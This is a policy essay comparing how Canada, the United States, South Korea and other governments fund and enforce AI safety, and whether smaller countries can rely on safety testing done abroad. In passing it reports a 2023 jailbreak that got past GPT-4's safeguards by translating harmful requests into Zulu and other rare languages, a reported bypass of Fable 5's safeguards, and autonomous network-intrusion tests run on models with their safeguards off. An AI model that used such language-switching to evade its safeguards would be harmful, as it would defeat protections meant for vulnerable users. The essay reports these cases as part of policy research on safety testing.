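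The Canadian government wants 250,000 new jobs and a leading public supercomputer by 2031, and 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, up from 12%. The Prime Minister's announcement of the strategy gave deadlines for the jobs and adoption targets, but not for the promises of stronger privacy and more open testing of models. The planned Canada Trusted AI Certification has no deadline or budget. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute, a policy think tank, told the Globe and Mail that the strategy seemed "mostly interested in adoption, and then worrying about the tough stuff later".

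The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, six days after the strategy, although counsel had predicted that the promised bills would wait until autumn. The Government of Canada (2026) said that providers of AI chatbots would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, and be open about when they report a user who may hurt somebody. A new commission could audit companies, order them to comply and penalise them if they did not.

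Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, tabled a privacy bill the following week. CFJC Today reports that the regulator could impose fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue for the most serious offences. This brought the total to four bills, including two earlier ones on deepfakes.

Enforcement of Canada's digital safety bill, C-34, is a long way off. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee on 5 December 2026 (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said that setting up the regulator would take at least 18 months after the bill passes (Osman, 2026, *Solomon says new laws will address Canada's AI trust deficit*). On that estimate, the regulator could not open before the middle of 2028 even if Parliament passed the bill in January 2027. The bill also leaves dozens of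 key issues to later regulations, according to the law professor Geist (2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). One member of Parliament defended this by saying that settling them all would take 1,500 pages.

The bills also do not cover "high-impact" AI systems in general. The previous government's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have, and it would have let a minister order such a system out of use if there was a serious risk of imminent harm. That act died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and Solomon has promised not to bring it back. For most AI systems, Canada relies on existing laws and a voluntary code, which 46 firms had signed by June 2026.

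In February 2026, a teenager who had exchanged disturbing messages with ChatGPT killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had not alerted the police. Solomon asked the safety institute to examine the company's procedures (Hemmadi and Osman, 2026, *Canada’s new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth*), but no Canadian regulator had the power to scrutinise the company's decisions or hold it to account (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*).

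Neither Solomon's earlier remarks nor the strategy's language about trust is a good guide to Canada's policy. In his first speech as minister, in June 2025, he said that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", Global News reported. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* reports that he did not want to saddle "the bucking bronco called AI innovation", but did want to stop it kicking people in the face. The speech would have led people to expect less legislation than followed a year later, while the "north star" language would have led them to expect more money for safety and earlier deadlines.

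### The United States

In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The American safety institute changed its name that June. Its budget was already small, and in 2024 Congress allowed the standards agency that houses it to spend up to $10 million on the institute.

A 2026 executive order gave AI security a larger place in policy but left out the institute. According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, the order gave the Department of Homeland Security until 2 July to plan how to improve cyber defences for federal computers and how to make the latest AI models available to hospitals, banks and utilities. By 1 August, the Treasury and two security agencies had to design a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. They also had to write a voluntary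 framework for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release.

These deadlines are earlier than most countries set for any kind of safety work, so the United States does well on the date test for cyber defence. It does worse on legal force, because a developer can decline to take part, and such a framework gives an agency no right to hold back a model even if it finds a dangerous flaw.

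Axios reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the institute was told to take down its recent announcement of new agreements to test models while the White House worked on the order. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said the administration might fail to carry out its own policy, partly because so many skilled people had left the government. A White House spokesperson replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's agenda.

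State laws provide some of what federal law lacks. California's law on the most advanced models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds. His order was weaker than the ban on most state regulation of private AI that Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) describe in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*.

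Bello y Villarino and Fraser are right, however, that the US government has kept strong safeguards for its own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to stop using high-impact AI systems that do not meet minimum standards for managing risk. An agency that assesses benefit claims may therefore have to stop using a program that a private company could use without breaking any federal AI rule.

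Trump's public statements shifted several times in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

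These remarks could support the claim that the United States takes AI risk seriously or the claim that it does not. The task force matters most, but how much depends on the funding and legal authority it gets. Horowitz had warned in June that the administration might change course quickly if the president's views shifted again. This uncertainty makes it hard for companies to plan, whichever policy they prefer.

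### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding but mild. Its official title puts the development of AI before the establishment of trust, and the law subsidises industry and imposes duties on companies. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and must label its output. Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" systems, which include those used in medical care, hiring, loan decisions and the supply of drinking water. Their providers must manage risks, explain results as far as they can, keep records and make sure people supervise the systems. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations must also identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life.

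The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a company with a yearly revenue of $1 billion takes in every ten or eleven minutes. The science ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none should arrive before late January 2027. The law's duties still apply during this grace period. The delay makes little difference to a large foreign developer, since the fine would hardly deter it anyway. A small Korean firm has more to gain, because it can use the year to find out whether its product counts as high-impact.

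The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but a company that ignores the order risks only the same small fine. The privacy regulator has so far had a more visible effect. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea on the regulator's advice. It restored them about two months later, after changing how it handled personal data.

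The law's most unusual feature is its support for certification. The ministry may pay for testing equipment, research and specialist training, and may help small firms get their products certified. Certification is not mandatory, but providers of high-impact AI must try to obtain it before launch, and state bodies buying such systems must give preference to certified ones.

South Korea still puts capability far ahead of safety in its spending. The government's budget proposal for 2026 included about 10 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) for AI, three times as much as the year before, and most of it was for computing power, research, training and adoption. South Korea places more legal duties on private developers than the United States does, but the penalties are light. It also gives developers a commercial reason to comply, which the American order does not.

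### Seven other governments

The table below applies the four tests to Britain, the European Union, India, Japan, Singapore, Australia and China, using their own documents.

Two of the seven, the EU and China, have detailed binding rules. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and announced InvestAI, a plan to raise money for AI, in February 2025. China issued its Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023, and its State Council issued the AI Plus guidelines, which set targets for adoption, in August 2025.

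Japan has an AI Promotion Act (May 2025) and an AI Basic Plan (December 2025). In India, the cabinet approved a spending programme called the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, and the electronics ministry published AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. Singapore's main documents are its second National AI Strategy (December 2023), its 2024 budget and a Model Framework for AI agents (January 2026). In June 2022, Singapore also announced a Digital Trust Centre, which later became its safety institute.

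The table's entries for Britain draw on the safety institute's founding paper (November 2023), the AI Opportunities Action Plan (January 2025), the Spending Review (June 2025) and the prime minister's announcement (November 2026). Australia published its National AI Plan in December 2025.

| | Money | Date | Legal force | Power to stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £500m more for a package that includes model testing and cyber defence (announcement, Nov 2026); £2bn for the Action Plan (Spending Review, June 2025) | Institute opened (founding paper, Nov 2023) before the Action Plan (Jan 2025) | No general AI law; Manchester Compact is a proposal (announcement, Nov 2026) | None for the institute, which is not a regulator (founding paper, Nov 2023) |
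| European Union | No separate safety figure in a plan to raise €200bn (InvestAI, Feb 2025) | Bans from Feb 2025, duties for general-purpose models from Aug 2025 (AI Act, 2024) | Binding, with fines of up to €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover (AI Act, 2024) | Authorities can order systems and models off the market (AI Act, 2024) |
| India | 0.2% for "safe and trusted AI" (IndiaAI Mission, Mar 2024) | Safety and computing funded together (IndiaAI Mission, Mar 2024) | Voluntary, alongside existing law (Guidelines, Nov 2025) | No new power (Guidelines, Nov 2025) |
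| Japan | No share set for safety (Basic Plan, Dec 2025) | Law covers promotion and risk together (Promotion Act, May 2025) | Duty to cooperate, without fines (Promotion Act, May 2025) | None; the state can investigate and advise (Promotion Act, May 2025) |
| Singapore | S$50m for the Digital Trust Centre (June 2022); over S$1bn for AI (budget, 2024) | Centre (June 2022) came before the strategy (Dec 2023) | Voluntary (Model Framework, Jan 2026) | No general power (Model Framework, Jan 2026) |
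| Australia | A$29.9m for a safety institute, beside A$460m for AI (National AI Plan, Dec 2025) | Institute to open in 2026 (National AI Plan, Dec 2025) | Existing laws (National AI Plan, Dec 2025) | Existing regulators only (National AI Plan, Dec 2025) |
| China | No share set for safety (AI Plus, Aug 2025) | Release rules (July 2023) came before adoption targets (AI Plus, Aug 2025) | Binding for services open to the public (Interim Measures, July 2023) | Regulators can suspend a service (Interim Measures, July 2023) |

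The EU has the strongest powers in the table but has postponed some of the duties it would use them to enforce. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, were to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for these systems. For AI built into products such as lifts and toys, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

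Defenders of the delay point out that the technical standards were late, so firms would have had to comply with rules whose details were still unsettled. That is a reasonable argument, but waiting gives job applicants 16 months less protection. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, so the EU has not postponed safety as a whole.

India is another case where wording is poor evidence of priorities and the budget is clearer. The ministry's guidelines list seven principles, with trust first, "innovation over restraint" third and safety last. Of the 10,372 crore rupees in the IndiaAI Mission (a crore is ten million), the cabinet assigned about 20 crore to safe and trusted AI, or about $2.5 million out of $1.25 billion. India therefore does safety work at the same time as capability work, but on a very small scale.

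Australia is the clearest case of a government that planned stronger rules and then dropped them. In September 2024 it proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but in the National AI Plan it decided to rely on existing law. The plan gives the safety institute funding equal to about 6.5% of the A$460 million for AI, a larger share than Canada's. But Bello y Villarino and Fraser report that the institute was still recruiting in March 2026. They add that the courts have heard almost no test cases on AI in areas such as negligence and discrimination, so nobody can be sure how far existing law applies.

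The Australian government sees certainty for business as an advantage of its approach, but Bello y Villarino and Fraser doubt that a policy with so many unfinished reforms provides it. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the plan favours building capability now and risks regulatory upheaval later. The commentary also urges Australia to develop its own AI or be left behind, so this critic wants more capability as well as more law.

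Britain does better on money and dates than on legal force. Its institute has tested advanced models since 2023, well ahead of most others, but it depends on developers' cooperation. The Manchester Compact is still a proposal to the G20 and binds nobody. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026. If talks with the G20 take years, countries that are in no hurry could delay British legislation.

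China scores highly on legal force and power to stop a service, and its rules for public chatbots came two years before its adoption targets. The State Council's targets in AI Plus are for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. But a high score shows only that the state controls AI services, and it also uses that control for political censorship.

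### What budgets leave out

The money test is the easiest of the four to misuse. Strategies usually list the cost of a safety institute but not what other regulators spend on AI. When a medicines agency examines software that reads X-rays, the cost appears in the health budget. Private companies' safety spending is even harder to find, because companies rarely publish it and have no common definition of it.

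Public budgets don't include what companies spend on safety, so a country that makes companies pay for it can look careless beside one that funds it from taxes. Renda and colleagues estimate that meeting the AI Act's requirements costs about €29,000 for each high-risk system. At that rate, the makers of a thousand such systems would spend €29 million, roughly what Canada has promised its safety institute.

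Capability spending is just as hard to compare. The American institute's $10 million is less than 0.01% of the $109 billion invested in American AI companies in 2024, but that figure compares a public budget with private investment and ignores what developers spend on safety. Comparing only public spending is fairer, although it understates the US commitment to AI by leaving out private investment.

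Governments also announce the same money more than once. Canada's 2025 budget committed nearly C$926 million to public AI infrastructure, of which C$800 million came from an earlier programme, according to BetaKit's *Minister Solomon*. The policy institute The Dais calculated that almost 90% of that budget's direct AI funding was not new. Counting old money again makes safety's share look too small if the money was for capability, and too large if it was for safety. Shares are also hard to compare between countries, because the totals cover different numbers of years, provinces and states play different roles, and only some totals include military projects.

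For these reasons, a difference between 2% and 6% may mean little. India's 0.2% is harder to dismiss, because a single programme lists both amounts for the same five years.

### Postponement, parallel work and safety as an industry

Most governments combine several approaches, so it is more accurate to classify their measures than to give each country a single label.

Australia postpones the most, having dropped its proposed guardrails and set up its institute late. Canada postpones enforcement, since money for adoption can be spent years before the new regulator opens. The United States has put off general federal duties for private developers and has tried to remove duties that state laws already impose. The EU has postponed one important part of a strict law.

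Other safety measures operate while capability is being developed. China checks public chatbots before release while promoting their use, and the EU already has duties in force for general-purpose models. Britain tests new models as developers produce them, and the American order provides for similar testing for cyber defence, though neither government can compel developers to take part. Japan and India also pursue safety and adoption together, but rely almost entirely on cooperation.

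South Korea and Singapore go furthest in treating safety as an industry. South Korea subsidises certification and favours certified products in public purchasing, while Singapore has developed voluntary testing services for companies. Britain encourages firms that sell AI assurance, and Canada hopes its certification scheme will open foreign markets and help buyers find trustworthy products. These policies give companies a reason to take part before any law requires it, but a firm that expects to fail the tests can choose not to take them.

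## Can a country rely on safety work done elsewhere?

A government that spends little on safety may be counting on others to do the work. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all the leading models, and those companies and a few safety institutes already test them. A middle power could therefore spend its own money on adopting the models and rely on the safety work done elsewhere.

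### The free-rider argument

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot stop anyone from using it. A published test result fits this definition. Suppose a thorough test of a new model costs 100, and the result is worth 120 to the country that built the model and 10 to each of 20 other countries. The builder has good reason to pay for the test, since it gains 20 by doing so. Each of the other countries then gets a benefit of 10 for free, whereas paying for the test itself would have left it 90 worse off.

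Much of this work is already available. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 advanced systems. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that in October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described how they had worked with the British and American institutes to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. If a developer fixes a safeguard because testers in London got past it, customers in other countries get the fix too.

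But free riding works only while somebody else pays. Suppose a safety result costs 100 and is worth 10 to each of 21 countries. No country would pay for it alone, although it would be worth 210 to them together. Free riding also works only if the testers publish their results. Other countries cannot count on seeing the results of classified tests, such as the tests for hacking that the American government has planned. Those who pay also choose what to study, and they mostly study dangers to themselves.

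### What transfers and what does not

Liz Orembo works on technology policy at the think tank Research ICT Africa. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise when a particular institution uses it on particular people. Findings about deployment risks transfer badly between countries, but findings about model risks transfer well, because a model that can help plan a cyberattack in California can also do so in Nairobi.

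| Safety work | How much a country can import | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous knowledge or hacking ability | Nearly everything, if it uses the same version of the model | Understand the results and warn those at risk |
| Testing whether safeguards resist attack | Most of it | Try attacks in its own languages |
| Measuring accuracy at a task | Methods, and some results | Repeat the measurement on local cases |
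| Protecting hospitals, power grids and government computers | Methods and warnings | Find and repair its own weak points |
| Responding to incidents | Reports of similar incidents abroad | Take complaints, stop the system and help the victims |

Safeguards are a borderline case because they are part of the model, but how well they work depends on the language. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, by translating harmful requests into Zulu and other languages that were rare in its training data. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but a country whose language few testers speak has reason to check whether they work in that language.

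Ordinary accuracy varies with language too. Orembo cites a United Nations scientific panel, which reported that translation software had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A tester in London or Washington would be unlikely to notice such an error, and it would not appear in an evaluation of whether the model can build weapons.

Aviation regulators have relied on one another's work for decades. Most countries accepted the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX with few checks of their own. After two crashes killed 346 people, China, the European Union and many others grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before the United States did. Few of these countries could have tested the aircraft from scratch, but they had kept the legal power to ground it and enough expertise to decide when to do so. The European regulator later did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

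### Spending on resilience

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht agrees that two countries will develop advanced AI and that the rest can do little to influence how. Safety advocates have often treated middle powers as a way to pressure the United States and China, through European law, a call for "red lines" at the United Nations or proposals for a treaty. Leicht thinks this approach was always doubtful and is now hopeless. If a European rule seriously hinders an American developer, the company can ask Washington to retaliate. Regulating foreign companies through access to a large market worked for privacy law partly because few politicians were paying attention, whereas all of them now pay attention to AI.

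Campaigning for global rules also has drawbacks at home. Few people understand both AI and government, and those who campaign have less time for national problems. They may also lose the trust of ministers, because a government short of money and influence will be wary of advisers who want it to use both on something that benefits the whole world.

Leicht recommends that middle powers prepare for AI that they cannot control. Rich countries whose governments are slow to act may be the first targets of criminals who use AI, so Leicht recommends funding technologies that defend against misuse. Middle powers' economies are also more exposed than that of the United States. If AI replaces American workers, the American government can tax the companies that profit and redistribute the money. A country whose workers lose their income to a foreign company has far fewer options, and a desperate government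 might cut off chip supplies to try to stop AI development, or start a conflict.

None of this supports cutting the safety budget. Leicht would move money and people from steering developers to building defences and deploying AI well, both of which fall within trust and safety work. Leicht accepts that helping governments with their AI strategies may reduce their immediate interest in safety regulation, which some safety advocates would find unacceptable.

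The case is weaker against cooperation than against coercion. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists Britain's AI Security Institute among those who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Britain thus helped check a leading American model without threatening anyone, because its testers were useful to the developer. Resilience also depends on testing, because a government can hardly decide how fast its hospitals must fix their software unless it knows how good the latest models are at breaking in.

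### Taking the seller's word

Someone who buys AI for a hospital needs to know whether a particular system is good enough to use next month. Abaniwonda (2026), in *AI for All Needs Assurance for All*, argues that Canada's strategy does little for such a buyer. A privacy law sets out what is illegal, and an agreement between governments sets out common principles, but neither shows whether a product works. The Canadian AI Safety Institute does research but does not check systems for buyers. From May 2027, Canada's financial regulator will require banks and other institutions it supervises to manage the risks of their models, including those they buy, each on its own. A large bank can afford that, but a credit union or a clinic will mostly have to accept what the seller tells it.

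A country that relies on sellers' claims instead of testing AI tools locally can face a higher risk of buying bad ones. Suppose 30% of the medical translation tools on the market would fail badly in the country's main language. Every seller says its tool works, so the buyer learns nothing from the claim and still faces a 30% risk. Suppose also that a local test would catch 80% of the bad tools and wrongly reject 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 tools, 6 bad ones and 63 good ones would pass, so the chance that a tool that passed is bad would be 6 in 69, or about 9%.

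Abaniwonda proposes that Canada provide testing as shared infrastructure, as its National Research Council already does for units of measurement. The safety institute, the research council, the standards body and three national AI institutes would together offer three levels of scrutiny. Most systems would get shared evaluation and red teaming, riskier ones would get a formal check against standards, and the most critical ones, such as software that advises doctors on treatment, would get mathematical verification.

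The lower two levels are more convincing than the top one, because nobody has a mathematical specification of good medical advice. The comparison with the kilogram is also limited, because a model that works well in Toronto may do badly in a clinic whose patients speak Inuktitut. A shared laboratory would save clinics most of the work, but they would still need to test the system on their own patients' cases. Abaniwonda does not estimate the cost.

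Many small countries import medicines based on European or American approvals, which come from public regulators who do not sell the drugs. For many AI systems, the only available evidence comes from the company that wants the contract. Abaniwonda's claim that a country is not sovereign over a technology it cannot evaluate independently is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it applies better to these AI systems than to medicines.

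Orembo also argues that foreign evidence can mislead even when it is honest. International safety proposals often assume that a country has working courts, a strong data protection authority, reliable electricity and journalists who expose failures. A company that publishes a damaging report in such a country can expect a lawsuit or an investigation, but the same report may have no effect in a country without these institutions. A credit-scoring system that works well for people with payslips can shut out market traders who have never had one, and an automated welfare system does more harm if people have nowhere to appeal.

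Some of these problems call for better courts and complaints offices more than for laboratory research. People would need a way to appeal against a welfare decision even if a clerk had made it by hand. Orembo also gives no figures for how often such harms occur, and part of her complaint is that hardly anyone can collect them. Costa Rica's science minister made a similar point at the United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, saying that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure.

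### What a national tester can find out

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published the results of a test of whether models can break into a well-designed company network by themselves. Its staff built a simulated network, had the security design reviewed and left no deliberate way in (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had expected the test to stay unbeaten "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

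The conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. A company with an alert security team would be harder to break into.

An ordinary customer could not have run this test. OpenAI's public models have safeguards meant to block such attacks, and the institute tested versions with the safeguards off. A bank running the test on its own subscription would probably learn only that the model refuses, not what criminals could do if they got past the safeguards or if a comparable model without any became available. OpenAI could find out, but it has a commercial interest in the answer. Building a realistic network that no model has seen in training also takes expensive specialists.

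The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, responded the same day. According to its blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the progress of the leading models is changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice to IT teams, which is to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours.

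A small country can rely on others for the main finding, since anyone in the world can read both documents, and it would waste its money by repeating the test. But somebody in that country has to read the advice, work out which of its hospitals and waterworks are exposed, and get them to act. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attacks the NCSC has seen since September exploit familiar weaknesses, only faster and more cheaply. Many of the attackers use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. A country can therefore suffer such attacks even if it has never bought an advanced model, and it must update its own computers because no foreign institute will do it.

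Testers can also measure how much time is left to prepare. Open-weight models have lately trailed closed ones in hacking by months, but the AI Security Institute warns that this gap does not predict how soon they will match the biggest recent advances. A government that wants to know how much time it has will need to keep measuring, or rely on someone else who does.

A respected testing institute may also give a country bargaining power. Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Britain was in talks with Anthropic to get British firms, especially in finance, supervised early access to the hacking model Claude Mythos Preview through the institute. Early access would let a bank find its weak points before criminals had a similar model.

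### When another government controls access

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. Reports that month that Europeans had been cut off were correct but incomplete. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

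Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption from the US restrictions and was told there was "zero chance". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the United States lifted them on 30 June, after 18 days.

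The episode is a problem for countries that hope to rely on safety work done elsewhere, because the order was meant as a security measure. It led to a shutdown that foreign users had no notice of and their governments could not appeal. Britain's institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, but this did not protect British customers from the shutdown. The interruption was short and older models still worked, so it is evidence that access can disappear suddenly, but not that it will disappear permanently.

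Some people have concluded that a country must build its own AI. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, argues that Britain cannot rely on its allies and should develop more of the technology itself. Brookings shows how hard that would be. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Japan's Noetra project is developing national models for robots and factories, but it plans to run them on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so the US government would still have leverage over it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also treats dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable, but argues that smaller countries can gain more control over how they deploy it.

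A cheaper precaution is to have a second model ready. Two American suppliers may not be enough, since the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Brookings suggests keeping open-weight models in reserve, because nobody can switch off a copy that a country already holds. But the best of these are mostly Chinese, and a leading one lagged far behind American models in safety. A hospital that might have to change models overnight should test the replacement beforehand, so a country that worries about dependence needs more and earlier testing.

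Testers' access to models also proved insecure. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the British institute, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports British fears that only Washington would review the most advanced models in future. Later that month it emerged that the White House wanted American officials to review new models before Britain did, "because they’re American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

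The American government dropped its objection in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and the institute's report on OpenAI's models followed in December. Even so, Dacombe's *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (2026) reasonably describes the institute's access as a system of patronage that depends on the goodwill of American companies and perhaps of their government. If Britain loses that access, so does every country that relies on British results. Governments that contribute nothing would also have little standing to object.

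### What a small state has to do itself

The work that a country cannot import is modest, and most of it requires no computing power. Even a small state needs:

- A list of the AI systems that its public services use, with their suppliers and versions. Without one, a government that hears of a fault abroad cannot tell whether it has the same problem.
- Tests of important systems in its own languages and on its own cases, before it buys them and after each major update.
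- An office that takes reports of harm, a team that responds to cyberattacks, and a way for people to appeal against automated decisions.
- The legal power to stop using a system, and a plan for carrying on without it.
- A few people who can read foreign test results critically and turn them into advice.

Local tests can cost little. Suppose a bilingual pharmacist checks 300 translated medicine instructions and finds no dangerous errors. If the tool made such errors 1% of the time, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in 300 cases, so its real error rate is probably lower. At five minutes a case, the check takes 25 hours, which a country that can afford the tool can also afford. The instructions must resemble those that clinics send out, and a health ministry may want an error rate far below 1%, which would take many more cases to establish.

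Countries can share the rest of the work. Orembo proposes a safety institute under the African Union, since few of the continent's 54 countries could staff their own. It would pool experts, test imported models and add African languages to international tests. Civil society groups, which often hear of harms before officials do, would help. Kenya has already joined the international network of safety institutes and set up a supervised scheme for trying out new AI applications. Brookings recommends that richer middle powers likewise pool work that needs scale, including testing, and keep national control over deployment and language.

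Countries could save a lot by sharing a testing team. If a full team costs $20 million a year and a local unit costs $1 million, a country that funds both alone pays $21 million. If ten countries split the cost of the full team and each funds its own local unit, each pays $3 million. The group also has more customers to offer a developer than any one member, which may help it get access to new models.

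Members of a shared institute can free-ride on one another by falling behind on their payments, and the largest member may insist that the institute work on that member's problems first. Brookings complains that European governments have spent years arguing over who will host AI projects, who will pay and who will get the jobs. The US government might also object. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter in which the State Department warned partners in an American-led supply chain initiative against joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. It is unclear whether anyone sent the letter, or whether it would apply to a testing institute.

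Relying on a single shared institute also exposes every member to the same mistakes. If the institute misses 20% of serious faults, adding a second one with the same miss rate but unrelated mistakes would reduce the share that both miss to 4%. Some duplication is therefore worth paying for, and a country that already has a good institute should keep it when it joins a shared one.

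## How safety certification could create market value

A country that runs its own testing institute may hope to recover some of the cost through certification. Buyers might pay more for AI systems that an independent body has examined, and foreign developers might pay to have theirs examined. Two economic models explain when this would work.

### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof described the basic problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers of used cars know whether their own car is good, but buyers don't. Buyers therefore offer only what an average car is worth, and owners of good cars refuse to sell.

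The same thing could happen when hospitals buy AI. Suppose half of the suppliers sell a safe system that is worth 100 to a hospital and costs 80 to make. The other half sell an unsafe one that is worth 40 and costs 30. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most 70, the average value. Safe suppliers cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market. Hospitals realise that only unsafe systems remain, and the price falls to 40.

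Each safe system would have been worth 20 more than it cost. If there are 50 suppliers of each kind and each has one system to sell, the market loses 1,000 in value, even though nobody has lied.

A market with hidden faults does not always fail. If at least two thirds of the suppliers are safe, the average system is worth at least 80, so safe suppliers can stay in the market. Companies already sell a lot of AI without certificates, partly because a customer who tries a product for a month will notice its common faults. The lemons model better fits rare faults, such as a wrong dose in one prescription out of 5,000.

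*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca et al., 2026) applies Akerlof's argument to AI. Developers who pay for safety teams and red teaming cannot charge more for their products, because less careful competitors make the same claims in their advertising. Investors also have trouble telling careful developers from less careful ones. In a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73% expected companies with better AI practices to be more successful financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey was small, and it measured investors' beliefs rather than their investments.

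Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a careful developer can hurt itself by publishing its test results, because a list of its product's weaknesses helps competitors and opposing lawyers. Companies that disclose nothing avoid this risk. Certification partly solves the problem because the examiner can study the faults in confidence and publish only the verdict.

### Certificates as signals

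In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence explained how good suppliers can set themselves apart with a signal that is harder for bad suppliers to get. For example, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to get a degree. If a degree is hard enough for everyone else, only able people will get one, and employers can rely on it as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

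Suppose a safety certificate costs a safe supplier 10 and an unsafe one 70, because the unsafe supplier has to invent records and hide faults from the examiner. A safe supplier can now sell its system for 100 and earn 100 − 80 − 10 = 10. An unsafe supplier would earn 100 − 30 − 70 = 0 with a certificate, but it can earn 10 by selling its system for 40 without one. So only safe suppliers apply, and hospitals can trust the certificate.

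Suppose a lax certifier approves unsafe suppliers for a fee of 20. They would earn 100 − 30 − 20 = 50, so they all apply. Once hospitals notice that half of the certified systems are unsafe, they offer 70 again. Safe suppliers now need 90 to cover their costs, so they leave. The price falls to 40, and nobody has a reason to pay for a certificate.

| Situation | Price of a safe system | Price of an unsafe system | Profit per safe supplier | Profit per unsafe supplier | Total gain with 50 suppliers of each kind |
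|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals can see quality | 100 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 1,500 |
| No certificate | Not sold | 40 | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Strict certifier | 100 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Lax certifier, after hospitals notice | Not sold | 40 | 0 | 10 | 500 |

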